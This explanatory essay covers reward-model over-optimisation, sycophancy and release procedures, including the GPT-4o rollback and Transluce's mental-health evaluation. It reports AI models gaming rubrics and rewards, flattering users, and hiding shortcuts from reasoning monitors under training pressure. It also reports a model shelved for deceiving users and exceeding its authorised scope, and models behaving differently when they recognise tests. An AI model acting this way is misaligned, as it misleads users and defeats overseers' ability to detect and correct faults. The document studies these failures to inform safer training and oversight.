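Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings to serve as the true score would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a chatbot's replies for the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the large one.

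The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When the chatbot writes n replies and sends the one with the highest proxy score, the true gain follows the formula d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty described earlier). For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). With invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among more replies has this effect:

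| Replies to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that choosing from 60,000 replies would be hardly better than choosing from 4. They derived it from tests with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the result of a later test with 60,000.

Simple random error can't produce such a fall. If half the variation in a reward model's scores reflects quality and half is random noise, replies that score 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point better in quality, but higher-scoring replies are still better on average. So the errors must have been of another kind, like the missing penalty for a reply made up entirely of questions.

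Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, and that correcting for length doesn't fix the problem. In the rubric training by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weaker judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

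In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also accounted for the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would then raise the maximum gain by only about 40%, and ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The formula fitted their experiments well, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The researchers again used a large reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted a model's replies instead of retraining it.

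### When two signals disagree

Developers often combine several signals, which can conflict. Suppose a candid reply to the woman scores 0.8 for following the developer's principles and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and principles have weight 1 − w, the combined score is 0.8 − 0.3w for the candid reply and 0.4 + 0.5w for the flattering one.

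| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher when approval has more weight than principles. Training then shifts the chatbot towards flattery, and the shift is larger when the developer sets a smaller penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. If approval has a weight of 0.6, a chatbot that initially wrote the two replies equally often would flatter 69% of the time with a drift penalty of 0.1, and 98% of the time with a penalty of 0.02.

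Giving approval a low weight is only partial protection, because training can also favour replies that get an undeservedly high score on the other signal. If the flattering reply adds "only you can decide", a careless judge might raise its score for principles to 0.7. With an approval score of 0.85 weighted at 0.3, its combined score would be 0.745, higher than the candid reply's 0.71.

### Love reactions as a reward

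Meta tried rewarding its chatbot for real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and gave the love score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each.

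| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing.

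Only about 0.1% of replies originally received a heart, so the 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The same training produced about 2,080 more replies with "bye" per 100,000. If those replies were still twice as likely to earn a heart, they would account for less than a tenth of the increase, so most of it probably came from the warmer, more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues observed. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that year because it was too agreeable in a similar way.

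Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. That is a loss in cases like the break-up, where the chatbot has heard only one side. Relationship support was among the uses where hearts increased most.

Han and colleagues defend the method by noting that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But users may return to a chatbot without benefiting from it, and Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations received more thumbs-up than usual. Han and colleagues favoured the version with a weight of 0.1, whose gain was uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%.

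### Choosing the winner of a leaderboard

A developer can over-optimise a score without using it as a reward, by testing many versions and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that the site's rules let a developer keep the weaker scores private. To measure the role of luck, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

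Arena, which runs the site, replied that the copies' margins of error overlapped and that any developer may test several versions. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new visitors vote. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

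A developer can get an inflated score by picking the top scorer from several versions, even when their margins of error overlap, because chance alone will put some versions above others. If 27 identical models each had a margin of ±20 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. New votes correct this kind of luck, as Arena argues, but they won't correct for a version that wins votes through its tone, because new visitors will like the tone too.

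Developers can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the gain might not have been the same with human voters. Most of the team worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the team criticised, but the comparison of identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

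### Meeting the criteria and missing the point

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubrics can fail badly in training, even though they spell out what a good reply contains and so should be harder to game than a heart reaction. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with medical rubrics, adding up a judge's separate scores for each criterion. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a second set of physicians' criteria, kept out of training, that measure whether a reply gets the main decision right for the particular user.

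The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case. In another reply, it advised calling 911 only after more than 2,000 characters.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Similarly, a chatbot could earn points for mentioning boundaries, communication and counselling, and lose very little for not asking whether the woman is safe.

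Mahmoud and colleagues measured the similar reversal mentioned earlier. When judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics the researchers examined rewarded a reply for including something, and under 9% went to checking that the reply was true or left out something undesirable.

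They therefore blame what the rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames adding up the points, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. To test this, its researchers kept every criterion unchanged but gave credit only when a reply met all the criteria in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up the points is part of the cause, and missing criteria could account for much of the rest. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that scores for some aspects of quality fall as the total rises. In these medical tests, a model judge, not clinicians, applied the physicians' criteria, so it is less certain how much quality fell than that it did fall.

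### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Training can also spoil a measure developers use to catch other faults. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also acted on this written reasoning.

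According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words to do with shortcuts became 61% rarer in a model's reasoning during training with a penalty on that reasoning. Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track shortcuts exactly, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

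A developer who counted only mentions would have seen a large improvement. Similarly, if a developer penalised a chatbot for reasoning that "she wants to hear it's his fault", the chatbot might stop writing this but continue to flatter the user.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It takes little compute, but in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it had the same effect as stopping training early, with no better true score at a given distance from the starting model. In the medical experiment with Qwen3-4B, raising the penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only by almost stopping learning, which means the penalty also prevents good changes.

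Stopping training early works only if the developer has a measure other than the reward for deciding when to stop. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues with a weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the end, long after a stricter panel's score had peaked. They suggest a measure that doesn't need a panel. The model writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how likely the model would be to write the same replies without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four main runs. But with the strong judge it kept rising to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model, so it can reveal a weak judge but not a bad rubric.

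Another option is to train several reward models and, for instance, use the lowest of their scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists such ensembles among the common remedies, and earlier research cited in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that ensembles reduce gaming without eliminating it. The developer pays to train and run each model. The models also share any mistake that comes from the raters, such as trusting a confident tone.

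The evidence that negative criteria help is weaker than one might expect. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B rewrote each group of criteria and ended it with a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled credit for the whole group. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, and the ordinary rubric score rose too. Without the failure clauses, the score on the physicians' criteria was still 34.5. That difference is small enough to be variation between runs, so most of the gain came from grouping the criteria. A language model can prepare the groups once, before training, so grouping adds little computation. But the trained model's replies were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, and its score on the physicians' criteria remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. Xia and colleagues instead compare replies on each aspect of quality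 separately, and report more stable improvement in chat, science and medicine.

Developers can also change the test as the model changes. The Pong-playing agent described earlier went wrong when researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn the quirks of one list. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics learns from the chatbot's latest replies, and results were worse without this adaptation. Fresh prompts and human raters would serve the same purpose, but the developer would have to pay more for new judgements throughout training.

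Keeping a measure out of training doesn't prevent over-optimisation, but it is how researchers discovered the fall in scores on the physicians' criteria. The developer gives up data it could have trained on. It also has to avoid using the held-out score too often to choose among versions, because the score would then become a target, like a leaderboard ranking.

### How hard and for how long

None of this is a reason to stop training on human-centred measures. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score rose before it fell. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score was still improving when training with the stronger judge ended. Adding up criteria, which had such bad results in medicine, raised the held-out score for writing by 16 points, though the researchers can't fully explain why. Gains from DynamicRubric also carried over to reasoning and coding tasks.

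Gentler methods can get real value from an imperfect measure. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a model wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks, and a judge used a model-written rubric to pick one. In 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the judge picked an honest answer in all 13. This was a small test, and choosing from five answers puts far less pressure on the rubric than training does. Imitation also did well in the medical experiment. Fine-tuning the untrained Qwen3-4B on example replies from the same rubric collection raised its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 66.3, although its score on a hard science test fell by 5 points.

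A developer training the chatbot on relationship advice could therefore save a copy of the model at regular intervals and have independent counsellors compare each copy with the original in a blind test like the one suggested earlier. The developer would stop training when the counsellors' preference for the new replies stopped growing, even if the reward was still rising. The first comparison has to come early, because when the researchers repeated the 300-step medical training, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

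## Deciding whether a retrained model can be released

Counsellors' comparisons can help a developer decide when to stop training, but the developer then has to decide whether the model is good enough to release. OpenAI got this decision wrong in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company's tests had looked good, although some of its testers had doubts.

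### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, OpenAI often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users liked the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

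Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (tests on prepared sets of prompts) of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like it. Employees who knew the Model Spec well also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

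OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease, and it chose to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

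The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because the model was tested on much the same kind of approval it was trained on, as InstructGPT was.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knows what it changed, which tests it ran and what its testers told it, but it is less sure why the model became sycophantic and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

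The thumbs data is a plausible cause, given what happened when Meta rewarded its chatbot for hearts. To confirm this, OpenAI would need to compare models trained with and without that data, as suggested for Anthropic's training scenarios, but it doesn't mention doing so in its account.

Changes that look harmless alone can also add up. Suppose a developer accepts any change that raises sycophancy by less than 2 percentage points. If three changes each raise it by 1.5 points, the combined model could be 4.5 points worse than the old one. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

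In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could help with advice that people come to regret, but not with harm they never notice, as with the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs. The company also planned to let people choose among several personalities, which gives them more control, but many may choose one that flatters them.

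More usefully, OpenAI promised in the later account to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

### A release procedure

A developer can start by going through its behaviour specification and writing a held-out evaluation for every failure it already knows about. It should run these evaluations on the final, combined model. Each one also needs a matching test for the opposite fault, such as refusing to give any opinion.

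Fixed tests only find faults that someone anticipated, so people who know the specification should also talk to the model freely. Ideally they would compare it with the current model without knowing which is which, and write down their impressions before they see any scores. Otherwise, they might dismiss their own doubts because of a good A/B result.

The small user trial should include questions about outcomes as well as approval. A week after a conversation about a relationship, the developer could ask the user whether the decision felt like her own and whether she had talked to her partner. A week is too short to show most effects on a relationship, but waiting six months before every update isn't practical.

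The developer should set its thresholds before it sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a narrow failure doesn't matter. Suppose the current model is sycophantic in 10% of test conversations and the limit for the new one is 12%. If the new model is sycophantic in 11% of 500 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 8.3% to 13.7%, so its true rate could be over the limit. With 5,000 conversations, the interval runs from 10.1% to 11.9%. The developer should release the model only if the whole interval is below the limit. If it blocked only models that were clearly above the limit, a model that was over it would be more likely to pass a smaller test, because the interval would be wider.

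If a limit depends only on the previous version, small declines can add up. If each update is allowed to be 2 percentage points worse than the last, five updates could raise the rate from 10% to 20%, so the developer also needs a fixed maximum.

A developer needs a rule for repeating tests, because a satisfactory model that takes many tests may fail one by chance. Retesting on new conversations is reasonable, but only if the developer limits the number of attempts in advance. A bad model with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

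Here are the results for an invented model, with 5,000 conversations in each of the first two tests and 392 users per group in the trial:

| Measure | Condition set beforehand | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies | Below 12% | 11% (10.1% to 11.9%) |
| No opinion when the user asked for one | Below 5% | 3% (2.5% to 3.5%) |
| "The decision felt like mine", a week later | No more than 0.2 standard deviations worse than the old model | 0.05 worse (0.19 worse to 0.09 better) |
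| Testers' impressions | No unexplained concerns | Three of eight find the replies "gushing" |

A retrained model may meet every numerical condition and still leave testers uneasy. Giving testers a veto could stop a release like the GPT-4o update, but it could also block good updates, because people get used to the old model and may dislike any change of tone.

A reasonable compromise is to delay the launch until someone has turned the concern into a test. The testers would pick out the replies that bothered them, and a colleague would write a criterion such as "praises the user for something unremarkable". A model judge, checked against human labels, could then apply it to several thousand replies from each version. If the new model does this much more often, the developer shouldn't release it. If there is no difference and the testers still object, a named person should make the decision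 and record the reasons. This might take a few days, which is short enough to accept for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The developer should also settle who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for severe risks such as cyberattacks. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A developer could use the same arrangement for problems like sycophancy. However, the leaders may be keen to launch, so the developer should publish its reasons whenever they overrule the advisers.

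### Transluce's mental-health evaluation

Outsiders can test models from several developers in the same way to see whether the industry as a whole is improving. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026, an average of about four conversations per user with each variant. AI judges then checked the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

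The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users find human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These figures don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used.

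Models improved much less when the danger was part of a task they were asked to do. They still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and sometimes with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, as when a model urges the user to seek support and then writes the suicide-related story they asked for. This is an improvement, because older models were more likely to produce only the harmful part, but a test that checks only for a helpline number would count the reply as a success. A release procedure should therefore set separate limits for helpful and harmful behaviour.

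Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research published in October that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to sources of help. This is compatible with Transluce's results, because referrals can increase a lot and still be too rare.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with the developer versions that most evaluators test. The apps showed banners pointing to sources of help, but were otherwise not generally safer than the developer versions. Kirgis and colleagues had found GPT-5 less helpful in ChatGPT than in the developer version. Developers should therefore run their release tests on the whole product, including its system prompt, memory and banners.

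Transluce needed the companies' cooperation to make the comparison, which could in principle affect its independence. It has published the transcripts, the judges' results and a template of its legal agreements with the companies so that others can check its work.

### How practice has changed

System cards, developers' reports on a model's safety tests, now give more space to how models treat their users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users, on conversations users had flagged, and on deceiving users. Its headings on health, hallucination and alignment don't mention sycophancy, although a broader section could include a test of it. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.7, described earlier, produced a sycophancy score. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and the GPT-6 Astra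 card has a section on this "metagaming".

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

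In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests it now acts on the results, as it promised after the GPT-4o update. But both faults matter most when a model carries out tasks for people, and deception is easier to recognise as a safety problem than excessive warmth. The case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a popular model for being too agreeable. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the models that followed, included a section called "Blocker Deception".

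OpenAI also uses its models internally before it releases them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour at this stage. Internal use is a good way to find out whether a coding agent exceeds its instructions, because employees give it real work. It is less likely to reveal bad relationship advice, since few people would discuss a break-up with a model that their employer is monitoring.

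### Monitoring after release

Some faults appear only when millions of people use a model, so the developer has to keep measuring after release. A language model can label conversations and report only totals and general patterns, so that employees don't need to read people's chats. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar approach for the mental-health evaluation, scanning users' chats and sending Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations.

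Such monitoring can detect a common fault quickly. Suppose the labelling model flags sycophancy in 9% of relationship conversations with the old version and 12% with the new one. With 2,000 conversations from each version, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In Anthropic's data, about 0.7% of conversations were requests for relationship guidance, so the developer would have to scan around 280,000 conversations per version to find 2,000. A large company handles that many in far less than a day. People still need to label a fresh sample of the new model's replies to recheck the labelling model's accuracy.

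User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, but only if users notice them. The reports are easier to interpret when people know that the model has changed. OpenAI did not actively announce the April update because it expected subtle effects, and it has since promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. Anthropic plans to hold follow-up interviews with people who have asked for guidance, which can reveal what they did after the chat ended. The developer should choose some interviewees at random, since people who volunteer or complain may have had unusual experiences.

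The developer should also decide before launch what would make it withdraw the model. For a common fault like sycophancy, it could withdraw the model if the rate exceeds the release limit in two successive samples. For serious harm, such as a model helping someone prepare for suicide, a few confirmed cases should be enough, because waiting for a statistically clear rise would expose more people to it. If the developer releases the model in stages to randomly chosen users, a worse result on the outcome survey should stop the next stage.

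None of this works unless the previous version is ready to run and someone on duty, including at weekends, has the authority to restore it. In the meantime, a change to the system prompt can reduce the harm, as it did for GPT-4o. But a rollback only protects people from further bad advice, so restoring the old model on Monday wouldn't undo the breakup if the woman had left her boyfriend that weekend because ChatGPT urged her to.
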